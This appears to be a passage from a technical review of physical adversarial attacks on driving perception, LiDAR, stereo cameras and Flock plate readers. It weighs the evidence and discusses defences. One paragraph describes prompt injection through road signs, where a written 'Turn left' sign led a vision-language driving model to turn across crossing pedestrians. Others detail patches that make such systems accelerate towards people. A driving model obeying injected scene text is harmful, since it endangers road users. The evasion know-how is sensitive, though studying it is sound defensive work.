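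Placement matters a great deal. Patches of random size in random positions fooled research models at most 24 per cent of the time, while optimised patches usually succeeded in at least 80 per cent of simulated tests. The main exceptions were two detectors trained on other image datasets, which largely or partly resisted the attack on stop signs. The low success rate of random patches makes it unlikely that the optimised ones work just by covering part of the sign.

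The researchers put a patch on a Japanese 30-kilometre-an-hour sign and drove each car towards it from 50 metres away at 5 kilometres per hour. A 2024 Toyota Yaris missed the altered sign on 12 of 20 runs and an unaltered one on 1 of 20. A 2024 Nissan e-Note missed the altered sign on 15 of 20 runs and the unaltered one on 2 of 20. These differences are too large to attribute to chance. Wang and colleagues had recorded no successful attacks on speed-limit signs, but they tested different cars and signs, and in daylight, so the results don't conflict.

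Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest that the patch overcomes the car's memory because it reflects light back from almost any angle, so it works for most of the approach. If these cars do store signs, the formula implies that, with five independent intervals, the patch needs a success rate of about 90 per cent per interval to hide the sign on 60 per cent of drives, and about 94 per cent to hide it on 75 per cent.

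Their drives with a research detector show the difficulty with stop signs. At 15 kilometres per hour, the car covers 5 metres in 1.2 seconds, about as long as the cars in the 2025 study took to store a sign. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the patch hid the stop sign or changed its label.

| Distance to the sign | Frames with an error |
|---|---|
| 45–50 m | 100 |
| 40–45 m | 100 |
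| 35–40 m | 99.8 |
| 30–35 m | 73.0 |
| 25–30 m | 64.5 |
| 20–25 m | 51.4 |
| 15–20 m | 73.5 |

The seven rates average 80 per cent, but multiplying them gives a system-level success rate of only 18 per cent. The car would usually recognise the sign eventually, but almost never before it was within 35 metres, which Tsuruoka and colleagues describe as a typical braking distance at urban speeds. The system-level figure therefore understates the danger at higher speeds if the attack works equally well there, but they tested nothing above 25 kilometres per hour.

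The attack also depends on darkness. Against stop signs, it became effective about 20 minutes before sunset, when the share of images with errors rose from 41.5 to 85.9 per cent. The version for an American 65-mile-an-hour sign still worked in much brighter light, with a patch covering about 6 per cent of the sign.

PatchCleanser, the certified masking defence, did not stop the attack and also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs. Tsuruoka and colleagues instead put one polarising filter on the headlight and another, at a right angle to it, on the camera. The patch preserves the polarisation of the light it reflects, so the camera's filter blocks the reflection, while the rest of the sign scatters the light and stays visible. For stop signs, the attack's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero. For speed-limit signs, it fell to zero on one model and 25 per cent on another. The defence requires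 new hardware on the headlights, and no one has tested it against an attacker who designs patches to get around it.

### Infrared light, invisible ink and written commands

Other recent attacks use light that people can't see but some cameras can detect. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, printed a pattern on transparent film and shone an infrared torch through it onto a sign. The printed squares block the infrared light, so those parts of the sign keep their normal colour while the rest shifts towards red in the camera's picture. The equipment costs less than $50 and is small enough to hide behind a bush. Unlike in earlier infrared attacks, the attacker can choose which wrong label the model produces.

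The attack's success rate against research models reached 100 per cent in some conditions, including from a vehicle moving at up to 30 kilometres per hour. It works only if the camera has no infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues argue that many manufacturers leave the filter out because it worsens vision in poor light, and they reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla, among others. Testing the complete attack on those companies' cars would be much more informative. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes a related method, in which the attacker paints a sign with fluorescent ink and later makes the ink glow with an ultraviolet lamp.

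Cars that use a vision-language model to interpret the road may be open to a simpler attack. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs*, draws attention to CHAI, which places written instructions in the scene for the model to read. In one test described by The Decoder, a sign reading "Turn left" led a driving model that normally braked for pedestrians to begin a turn while people were crossing the road. The researchers used simulations and a small robotic vehicle rather than production cars. Because the model read the sign correctly and then followed it, the attack is closer to prompt injection than to evasion, and a more accurate sign detector would not prevent it.

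## Attacks on steering, braking and depth sensing

A wrong output from a car's perception model causes harm only if it changes how the car steers or brakes. The output first goes to a tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns these into steering and pedal commands. Each of these stages can cancel an error, pass it on or make it worse.

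### A patch on the road surface

Automated lane centring steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane, but the driver is supposed to stay ready to take over. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), Sato, Shen and colleagues attacked the lane centring in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in ordinary cars. OpenPilot detects the lane lines with a neural network, plans a path midway between them and steers along it.

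Fooling the network in a single camera frame has almost no effect on the car's path, because the software limits how fast the steering angle can change. In the cars studied, the limit was 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. If one bad frame leads to a command for 90 degrees, the steering angle changes by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives, and the car shifts sideways by about 0.3 millimetres at 45 miles per hour. The attack therefore has to work in many consecutive frames. Each success also moves the car, so the camera then views the patch from a position the attacker may not have planned for.

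Sato and colleagues dealt with this by putting a simple model of the car's motion inside the optimisation:

1. Paste the current patch onto the road in a recorded video frame.
2. Run the lane detector and compute the steering that would follow.
3. Work out where the car would then be, and warp the next recorded frame to match that viewpoint.
4. After a series of frames, adjust the patch so that the detected lane bends further to the chosen side, and repeat.

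The patch looks like a dirty road repair. It uses only shades of grey and leaves the painted lane lines intact. In the main tests it was 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long.

The researchers used 40 ten-second recordings, half from motorways and half from local roads, and tried to steer the car both left and right in each, giving 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of how long drivers take to react to a hazard. The faintest patches succeeded in 97.5 per cent of scenarios and the two stronger versions in all of them, after about 0.9 seconds on average, so even an attentive driver would usually react too late. The motion model made a large difference. With a patch area 12 metres long, the full method succeeded in 66 per cent of scenarios, while a patch optimised for many views of a single frame never succeeded.

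All 80 scenarios used patches digitally inserted into video. Sato and colleagues tested the physical steps separately. A patch printed at one-twelfth scale produced a steering command of 24.5 degrees, close to the 23.4 degrees they had designed it for. They also fed a recorded attack into a Toyota Camry, bypassing the camera and lane detector, and the car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs, although its automatic emergency braking was on. The evidence for each step is good, but no car drove over a full-size printed patch. The attack also assumed full knowledge of the software. Across three older versions of the lane detector, patches transferred 63 per cent of the time on average.

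A projector can also create false lane lines. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used one to steer small research cars off course at walking pace.

### How tracking absorbs missed detections

Hiding an object is a different problem, because the tracker keeps a record of it even when the detector misses it. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs altered by three published methods, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors missed them. They then applied the same miss rates to a simulated car with a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and speed control from OpenPilot.

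The most effective attack by the usual measure had a success rate of 71.2 per cent, but the car stopped correctly in every run under every attack, at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

The 71.2 per cent figure is misleading. It comes from using RP2, the method behind the 2017 stickers, against YOLOv2, an old detector. The table shows how often YOLOv2 detected each sign, in per cent.

| Distance | Unaltered sign | Altered sign |
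|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100 | 58.2 |
| 5–10 m | 100 | 90.0 |
| 10–15 m | 71.3 | 76.2 |
| 15–20 m | 31.3 | 34.6 |
| 20–45 m | 0 | 0.1 or less |

The success rate is the average miss rate over nine distance bands, and in the five farthest bands the detector never found the unaltered sign either. Averaged the same way, the unaltered sign has a "success rate" of 66 per cent, so most of the apparent effect came from the detector's short range.

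The tracker then removes much of what is left. It typically starts following an object after detecting it in a few consecutive frames, and drops it only after R consecutive frames without a detection. If the detector misses the sign with probability q in each frame, independently, the chance of missing it in a given run of R frames is

q × q × … × q = q^R

With q at 70 per cent, the attack's chance of success is about 12 per cent for R = 6, Apollo's setting, and less than one in a million for R = 40, a setting from a research paper. For an even chance at R = 40, the attack would have to work in about 98 per cent of frames. It also has to work before the car reaches its braking distance, about 15 metres at 30 miles per hour. Another attack left the sign visible in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the car had ample time to register it.

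Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the whole system. They focused the optimisation on distances between the braking point and the farthest point at which the detector normally finds the sign, and weighted the sign's apparent sizes by how often a moving camera would record them. The share of runs in which the car drove past the stop line rose from zero to an average of about 70 per cent, ranging from 10 to 100 per cent depending on the attack and speed.

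The reassuring first result also depends on the object and the settings. With gentler braking, one of the original attacks caused some violations. An existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in 47 per cent of simulated runs without any redesign. The simulation may also have made the tracker look more reliable than it is, because it dropped detections at random. On a real road, missed detections probably come in clusters, and a long enough cluster causes a tracker to lose track of the object.

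### Driving models without a separate tracker

Many newer systems use one network, or a few trained together, to turn camera images directly into a planned path. They may have no separate tracker to remember a detected stop sign from one frame to the next. *AD²* (2026) reports that disturbing only some of the camera frames significantly degraded such systems in closed-loop tests in CARLA, a driving simulator.

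In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a closed-loop attack to divert a car to a destination the attacker chose, without crashing it. The attacker drives ahead of the victim with a screen and a camera on the back of their car. Beforehand, they compute a set of patches for five steering angles, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. The computation resembles adversarial training with the roles reversed. An inner step searches for the background and sensor changes that weaken the patch most, and an outer step improves the patch against them. On the road, software estimates how far the victim has strayed from the attacker's route and displays the patch that should steer it back.

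In CARLA, the attack diverted each of two driving models on 34 of 39 routes. It succeeded in 25 of 26 runs on routes with one junction, but in 20 of 26 on routes with three, because the attacked model keeps steering back toward its own route. A filter that smooths out busy patterns reduced success on one-junction routes from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. Heavy rain and a low sun could also defeat the patches.

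The main results lack a comparison with the same lead car showing a blank screen, so some of the effect may come from the victim's tendency to follow the car in front. The physical test was much more modest than the simulation: a small hobby car, the Donkey Car, drove indoors behind another with a phone on its back. The rear car was set to go straight, and patches for left and right changed its average steering angle to about 20 degrees left and 13 degrees right. This shows that a screen can influence steering outside a simulator, but not that an attacker could steer a full-size car across a city.

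*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) examines planners that score a fixed list of up to 16,384 possible paths and choose the one with the highest score. The four planners it tests have no separate check that rejects a path leading into another car. If a safe and an unsafe path have similar scores, a small change to the image can reverse their order.

An attacker who could alter the front camera's pixels by up to 8/255 caused collisions in 26 to 51 per cent of scenes. Universal patches pasted onto nearby vehicles were less effective. The table gives the percentage of scenes with a collision across a large set of driving logs.

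| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

The patch made collisions about ten times as common for DiffusionDrive but hardly affected GTRS-DP. On one driving log, all four planners had collision rates of 25 to 33 per cent, but these rates are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests only a dozen scenes and one to three extra collisions per planner. The collision rates are more informative than the "attack success rate" that Bouzidi and colleagues also report, because random patches score 42 to 55 per cent on that measure across all logs.

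The benchmark, NAVSIM, scores a planned path against recorded traffic that doesn't react, and the camera images don't change with the plan, so these tests were not closed-loop. They don't measure whether a planner that chose a bad path in one frame would correct it in the next or keep making the same mistake.

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked driving systems built on vision-language models by placing patches on a bus shelter and a billboard in the CARLA simulator. One patch was meant to make the system accelerate towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and the other to make it turn right into a concrete barrier. The researchers computed each patch with about 6,000 queries and no access to the model's weights.

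With a patch, the three systems recommended the dangerous action in 73.5 to 76.0 per cent of frames, compared with 3.8 to 6.3 per cent without one. The errors lasted for six to eight sampled frames in a row, so waiting for a few frames to agree would not have helped. At two frames per second, that is at least three seconds, in which a vehicle moving at the crossing test's 30 kilometres per hour travels about 25 metres.

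Some systems failed even when they had detected the danger. Under attack, LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48 per cent of frames but recommended accelerating in 68 per cent, so in some frames it must have done both. However, Fernandez and colleagues measured recommendations per frame, not crashes, and did not test printed patches. A production car might also have an independent emergency brake that overrides the recommendation.

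### Stripes that change an object's distance

Braking depends on distance as well as recognition. A stereo camera estimates distance from two lenses set slightly apart. It finds the same point in both pictures and measures the shift between them, called the disparity. *DoubleStar* (2021), an earlier attack that exploited lens flare, describes the two stages as matching and triangulation. For a simple pair of parallel lenses, the triangulation is

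Z = f × B / d

where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the lenses and d the disparity in pixels.

The weak stage is matching. The software compares a small area in the left picture with areas at various shifts in the right one, and picks the shift with the lowest cost, meaning the smallest mismatch. If the surface has a pattern that repeats every s pixels, then, as *DepthVanish* (2025) puts it,

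C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for any whole number n

where C is the matching cost at point x. One stripe matches the next about as well as it matches itself, so several distances look equally plausible.

If the lenses are 12 centimetres apart and the focal length is 700 pixels, an obstacle 10 metres away has a disparity of 8.4 pixels. If its stripes repeat every 4 pixels, a disparity of 4.4 pixels matches equally well and puts the obstacle at 19 metres, while a disparity of 12.4 pixels puts it at 6.8 metres. The overestimate is larger than the underestimate because distance is inversely proportional to disparity.

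*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) used simple repeating patterns to make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer on the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera. The attacker needs only a pattern with a suitable spacing, with no gradients, surrogate model or optimisation. The paper found the same weakness in two classical matching algorithms, three deep-learning models and a model that combines stereo with laser measurements. The learned models are presumably vulnerable because they face the same ambiguity as the classical algorithms when matching the camera's two pictures.

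According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was. In a real-world driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. Tests in the CARLA simulator extended the result to 40 kilometres per hour. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error with no attacker involved. This gives manufacturers a reason to fix the weakness even if they doubt anyone would exploit it.

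A repeating pattern doesn't always work. In *DepthVanish*, when a patch simply repeated a pattern, the system still estimated that an object 7 metres away was at 7.1 metres, and the researchers turned to optimisation instead. Bhupathiraju and colleagues, who used different systems and patterns, trace the weakness partly to how cameras sample and calibrate pixels, so an attack's success may depend on the pattern's exact spacing. Their proposed defence uses the similarity scores from matching to detect ambiguous cases and suppress the false depth.

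### False echoes and hidden objects in LiDAR

LiDAR measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses. A delay of 67 nanoseconds, for example, corresponds to an object 10 metres away. An attacker can fire laser pulses at the sensor, timed to appear as false points in its three-dimensional map, and enough points in the right arrangement look like a car.

Injecting false points into a sensor's data is harder than sticking a patch on a sign, because the attacker has to aim at the sensor and can inject only a limited number of points over a narrow angle. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) conclude that creating a false object within 5 metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors. Such an object would be the most direct way to cause hard braking.

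The later software layers may be easier to exploit. If a false car moves steadily at medium range, the tracker can register it as an object, and the prediction module then projects its path. If that path crosses the victim's, the planner may brake hard even though no false object came close. The tracker, which protects against a missed stop sign, can therefore make the system more likely to treat a false car as real.

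Other attacks remove objects or need no laser. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), electromagnetic interference from an antenna aimed at a vehicle hid objects from its LiDAR with an 83.5 per cent success rate, but the antenna was within 4 metres of the sensor and the vehicle was moving at less than 10 kilometres per hour. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors to redirect the LiDAR's beams, which added or removed objects and caused hazardous behaviour in Autoware, an open-source driving system.

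A car can also use LiDAR to work out where it is, by comparing each scan with earlier ones or a map. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, injected false points that made the position estimate drift, even in cities and indoor spaces with many landmarks. They could detect the attack and limit the drift by comparing the estimate with readings from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own acceleration and rotation and aren't affected by a laser aimed at the LiDAR.

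### How much a second sensor helps

Sensor fusion combines data from cameras and LiDAR, and often radar. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish two main designs. Early fusion merges the raw or lightly processed data before detecting objects. Late fusion detects objects with each sensor separately and then matches the results, for example by checking whether a LiDAR bounding box overlaps a camera bounding box.

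The protection depends on how the system handles conflicting sensor reports. Suppose an attack fools each of two sensors 10 per cent of the time, independently. If the car accepts an object only when both sensors report it, a false object appears 1 per cent of the time, but a real one disappears 19 per cent of the time, because fooling either sensor is enough. If the car accepts an object when either sensor reports it, the figures are reversed. Requiring both reports therefore makes phantom braking rarer but missed obstacles more likely.

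*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that simple LiDAR spoofing succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against some fusion algorithms, but it also introduced the frustum attack, which compromised all eight perception algorithms tested, including those using fusion. A camera records an object's direction much more precisely than its distance, so a box drawn around an object in its image corresponds to a long, widening region of space called a frustum. If an attacker places false LiDAR points inside that region but at the wrong distance, they are still consistent with the camera image, and the car may misjudge how far away a real vehicle is.

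An attacker can also create one object that misleads several sensors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 3D-printed object whose shape hid it from both camera and LiDAR and let it evade every fusion-based detector tested. Later researchers extended the idea to radar. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) instead attacked fusion models through the camera alone, although LiDAR supplies most of their depth information.

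Fusion also makes detection depend on the timing of sensor data. In a test reported in *Safety in Embodied AI*, delaying the LiDAR data by one frame reduced a fusion model's detection accuracy by 88.5 per cent. An attacker would probably need access to the car's internal data to cause this delay, unlike someone who leaves an object in the road.

A second sensor therefore makes an attack harder, most clearly when the attacker cannot reach both sensors through the same object or signal. It is unclear how much harder it makes attacks on production vehicles. Khan and colleagues found that only a few of the 48 attack studies they reviewed targeted sensor fusion. They tested their own example, which combines an infrared laser with LiDAR spoofing, only in digital simulation.

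### What a failure costs a robotaxi operator

A driverless car has no driver to correct a wrong decision. Sun and colleagues list Waymo's robotaxis in the United States, Baidu's in China and Aurora's driverless lorries in Texas as commercial services already on public roads. Waymo had about 2,500 robotaxis in late 2025, and Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week that October. Cars in a fleet share much of their software, so an attack that works on one may work on many.

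One failure can quickly damage a whole business, as it did at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because regulators said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, recalled 950 cars and cut about a quarter of its staff, and its chief executive resigned.

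The largest federal penalties were $1.5 million from the road-safety regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, both small by comparison. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it since 2016. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the accident doesn't account for the whole loss. No one had attacked the car, but an attack that caused a similar injury could also put an operator's permits at risk.

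An operator might also struggle to recognise an attack. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes involving automated vehicles reported to US regulators between July 2021 and May 2024. An investigator would have to distinguish a crash caused by a deliberate pattern from many ordinary failures, and the attacker might have removed the pattern by then.

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco used a much simpler method to stop Cruise and Waymo cars. They placed traffic cones on the bonnets, and the cars stood still until someone removed the cones. This worked because the cars were cautious, and anyone with a cone could repeat it without a computed pattern or knowledge of the software. Sun and colleagues mention related research in which harmless-looking objects made driving planners stop the car indefinitely. A stationary car is much less dangerous than one that leaves its lane, but it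 blocks traffic and earns nothing.

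## Roadside cameras and the wrapped Toyota

Roadside cameras are used to recognise cars, and the attacker is usually the driver, who wants to pass without leaving a record. The American company Flock Safety supplies number-plate readers to police departments and neighbourhood groups. *Flock's 80,000 AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras Can Find Your Car* (Carter, 2026) describes the size of its network, and *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (OPB, 2026) reports that the network captures billions of plates a month.

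In a typical plate reader, software or a sensor detects a passing vehicle, and the camera saves a picture. A model then reads the plate, and a database stores the result with the time and place. Police can search these records later or receive an alert when a wanted plate appears. An evader can try to stop the system from detecting the vehicle, or can interfere only with how the model reads the plate.

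### Thirty-one million trials

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist in Kansas City, tried to stop the camera from registering the vehicle. He started his project, noRecognition, after worrying that cameras could track people who attend protests. According to *No Recognition* (Wilmore, 2026), he began with clothing. He photographed people in plain clothes, digitally replaced the clothes with a generated pattern, and measured how the output of several detection models changed.

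A reinforcement learning model produces the patterns by trial and error. Each attempt gets a score for how well it hides the person from the detectors, and over time the model learns which shapes and colours tend to prevent detection. Swearingen calls this teaching the model "how to paint". This kind of search doesn't need gradients, but it takes many attempts. He has run about 31 million tests in a year, or roughly one per second. He told Wilmore that a larger machine, paid for by a local start-up programme, could do in three months what would have taken his home computer seven years.

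According to the technology site TechSpot, Swearingen said the model had produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tested, including software used in systems associated with Flock's plate readers. A single pattern may not defeat all 11, however. In Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, he explains that a pattern that beats one detection model often fails against others, and he is still looking for one that works on many at once.

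The list of models in hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a secondary account, includes five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models, but no vehicle detector. Outsiders can't easily check the results, because Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't train their models on them. He also has a product to sell, patterned clothing, and a crowdfunding campaign for it raised more than $40,000 against a goal of $5,000.

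### What the Flock camera did

Swearingen presented the project on 7 August 2026 at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Donut Media, a YouTube motoring channel, had helped him wrap a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a noRecognition pattern for a drive past a Flock camera. According to TechSpot, he said afterwards that the test had proved the pattern worked. The first reports relied on his account, although Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

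The result looked much weaker in the video. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras*, the camera identified the unwrapped car as a vehicle with more than 90 per cent confidence. When the pattern was on the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team covered the windows as well. Swearingen said that the camera saves no picture if its confidence is below 75 per cent.

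The last result is a success against a deployed product, and most attacks in the research literature are never tested on one. But the report doesn't give the number of passes or mention a test with plain vinyl over the windows. Windows help make a car recognisable, so covering them in any colour might have lowered the camera's confidence. Without that comparison, no one can tell how much of the effect came from the pattern.

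The testers could also check how confident the camera was and change the wrap accordingly. A driver on a public road gets no such feedback and wouldn't know whether the wrap had worked.

Accounts differ on whether a successful attack leaves any footage of the car. In August, the security company Bitdefender wrote that the camera would still record footage showing the car to a human viewer, and that only the software would fail to log it. Swearingen later said that the camera saves no picture below its threshold. If so, an investigator may have nothing to look at. Flock does not appear to have responded publicly to the test.

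### Why the effect shrank

One likely reason is transfer. The 11 open-source models were surrogates, and the Flock camera runs its own software. If the pattern on the Yaris was found by searching against person and face models, it had to transfer to a different kind of object as well as a different detector.

According to Carscoops, the camera also uses cues other than the painted surface, such as the car's general shape, wheels and heat. But those cues can't have been enough by themselves, because the camera stopped triggering once the team covered the windows.

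A more careful experiment on another car supports the same conclusion. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, covered a Peugeot 307 in a pattern that earlier work had optimised against YOLOv3 in simulation on a different model of car. They had to stretch and crop the pattern to fit, enlarge it from a version made for a 1:24 scale model, and print it on matt film. They compared 394 photographs of the car with and without the wrap. The table shows how often three detectors missed the car, in per cent.

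| Detector | Simulation, plain | Simulation, patterned | Real car, plain | Real car, patterned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8 | 59.5 | 3.9 | 17.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2 | 63.2 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| RT-DETR | 13.1 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

In simulation, the pattern raised YOLOv5's miss rate by about 31 percentage points, compared with 13 on the real car. For RT-DETR, which uses a newer transformer design, the increase was 50 points in simulation and almost nothing outdoors. The simulated pictures were evidently difficult even without an attack, since YOLOv5 missed more than a quarter of the plain cars in them. A pattern that makes a detector miss a car in a difficult picture may have little effect in a clear photograph.

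Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Di and colleagues took the two sets of photographs about a week apart, and two older detectors missed the patterned car slightly less often than the plain one. In another 200 pictures taken between late afternoon and twilight, YOLOv5 missed the patterned car only 7.6 per cent of the time, probably because the camera recorded less of the pattern's detail.

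Di and colleagues also found that the windows, wheels and headlights, which the film left bare, helped the detectors recognise the car. In drone pictures, which showed mostly the roof, detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone. There were only 26 of these pictures, but the result fits Woo and Lee's success with roof patches and the Yaris test, in which the outcome depended on the windows.

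The detection threshold also affects whether an attack succeeds. In one photograph, the pattern lowered a detector's confidence from 0.90 to 0.74. Di and colleagues counted any score above 0.25 as a detection, so this attack failed. A camera with a 75 per cent threshold would have ignored the car. Scores from different models aren't directly comparable, but a threshold as high as the one Swearingen describes would make evasion easier. The owner could lower it, but the camera would then take more pictures of things that aren't vehicles.

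Another option is to trigger the camera without a vision model. A teardown on the website CEHRP (2022) found that a motion sensor triggered an older Flock camera, so the camera probably photographed pedestrians and bicycles too. A pattern on the bodywork would not have stopped that camera from taking a picture.

### From a printed patch to patterned shirts

Most work on hiding from surveillance cameras concerns people. In 2019, Simen Thys and two co-workers at KU Leuven in Belgium printed a colourful patch that a person could hang around their neck. *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (Tangermann, 2019) reported that the patch hid test subjects from object-recognition software. The researchers computed it much as Brown and colleagues had computed the toaster sticker, but to lower the confidence of a detector, an early version of YOLO, that any object was there.

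Lim, Davis and colleagues (2020) then studied how well such patterns transfer between detectors, using single detectors and groups of them as surrogates. They also tested the patterns on printed posters and clothes. Someone walking past an unknown camera needs a pattern that transfers, and transfer remains the weak point of these attacks. Zhang and colleagues' patterned clothes fooled an undefended detector, but they had used that detector to compute the pattern. Yan and colleagues tested their transferable patch on volunteers who were much closer to the camera than they would be to most street cameras.

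There is less evidence that clothes on sale or on show work. The Berlin artist Simon Weckert has made a "Digital Camouflage" shirt aimed at YOLO detectors, and Koebler (2026) describes watching a demonstration in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*. Such a demonstration shows that the shirt can work on the detector used, but not how often it would work with other cameras, distances or poses. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) worries that such products are mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust them without serious testing. A protester who relied on an untested shirt could be worse off than one who assumed the cameras worked.

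### What a missed read costs

One missed read usually matters little to the police, because a car passes many cameras. The hiding attack has to work every time, as it does against a car that remembers a stop sign. Suppose a wrap defeats each camera 90 per cent of the time, independently. The car would then have a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, chance of passing ten cameras unrecorded. But real cameras in one network share software, so their failures would tend to coincide, and a wrap that beat one might beat most of them.

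The Drive's *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over Stolen Plates* shows how later reads make up for gaps. Officers followed a journalist's borrowed Range Rover around town for days and kept losing the trail. They stopped it after a camera reported it turning into a shop one morning, but the car wasn't stolen. The case illustrates false alarms better than evasion, and false alarms may well be the larger problem for the cameras' owners. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32 per cent of the cars that Flock cameras flagged as stolen were false positives. It also reports that Roseville, California, found that its cameras read plates correctly only 29 per cent of the time. If ordinary errors are anywhere near that common, a few wrapped cars would make no visible difference to the system's performance.

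Police leaders say the cameras help them find stolen vehicles and missing people, and a missed read matters more in such a search if it would have been the only lead. Toll road and car park operators may also lose a payment each time a camera misses a plate. A cheap attack that many drivers could use would worry these operators more than a full wrap, which is expensive and slow to apply. OPB reports that some opponents of the cameras have used the simpler method of vandalising them. The owner then has to repair the camera and gets no records from it in the meantime.

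The wrap also makes the car much easier for people to notice. Carscoops remarked that the Yaris would be easy to pick out of a line-up of a million cars. This is a serious drawback because Flock's system doesn't depend on the plate alone. *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a 2024 presentation by the company on Flock's "Vehicle Fingerprint", which lets police search for decals, bumper stickers and roof racks. A common car with no markings is hard to single out this way, but one picture of a uniquely patterned car is enough for an officer to give others an unmistakable description.

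The same applies to clothes. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police had used Flock cameras to search for people at least hundreds of times, with descriptions such as "person wearing orange vest and construction hat". A loud shirt that fails to hide its wearer makes them easier to find with such a search. Swearingen knows this and wants patterns that a person sitting next to the wearer wouldn't notice. This limits the available colours and shapes, which may make the patterns less effective.

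### Laws on altered plates

A change to the number plate can be much less conspicuous than a wrap. Benn Jordan, who appeared in Donut Media's video, has shown a clear plate sticker that leaves the characters readable to people but confuses plate-reading software. *YouTuber Invents Device That Makes License Plates Disappear When Passing Flock Cameras* (Charles, 2026) describes a more elaborate approach and the legal questions it raises. Neither method hides the rest of the car, and Flock's product page, quoted in Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic*, lists make, colour and body type among the details its cameras capture.

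Plates are also the part of a car that the law protects most closely. In October 2025, Florida made it a crime to knowingly put material on or around a plate if it interferes with the plate's legibility or with the ability to record it. The penalty is up to 60 days in jail and a fine of up to $500. Because the law covers recording, a sticker that people can read through may still be illegal if it prevents a camera from recording the plate. Florida also bans devices made to obscure plates, with heavier penalties for selling one or using one to help commit a crime.

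Such a law raises the penalty for drivers who are caught, which can happen by ordinary means such as a traffic stop, but it doesn't make the software harder to fool. An operator could also look for plates that the software repeatedly fails to read even though they are sharp in the picture. Rules differ between states, and some may not cover a sticker that changes nothing a person can see.

A patterned wrap on the doors and bonnet probably falls outside plate laws like Florida's, since it doesn't cover or alter the plate. But most states restrict how much drivers may darken or cover the front side windows, and covering the windows was what made the Yaris test work.

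## Malware scanners and phishing filters

Developers of malware scanners have to assume that any file may come from someone who wants the scanner to fail, whereas most drivers who pass a roadside camera aren't trying to hide from it. Developers of filters for phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted company to steal passwords or money, have to make the same assumption. The attacker writes the whole file or web page, can make another at little cost, and may earn money each time one gets through.

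### One addition for most malware

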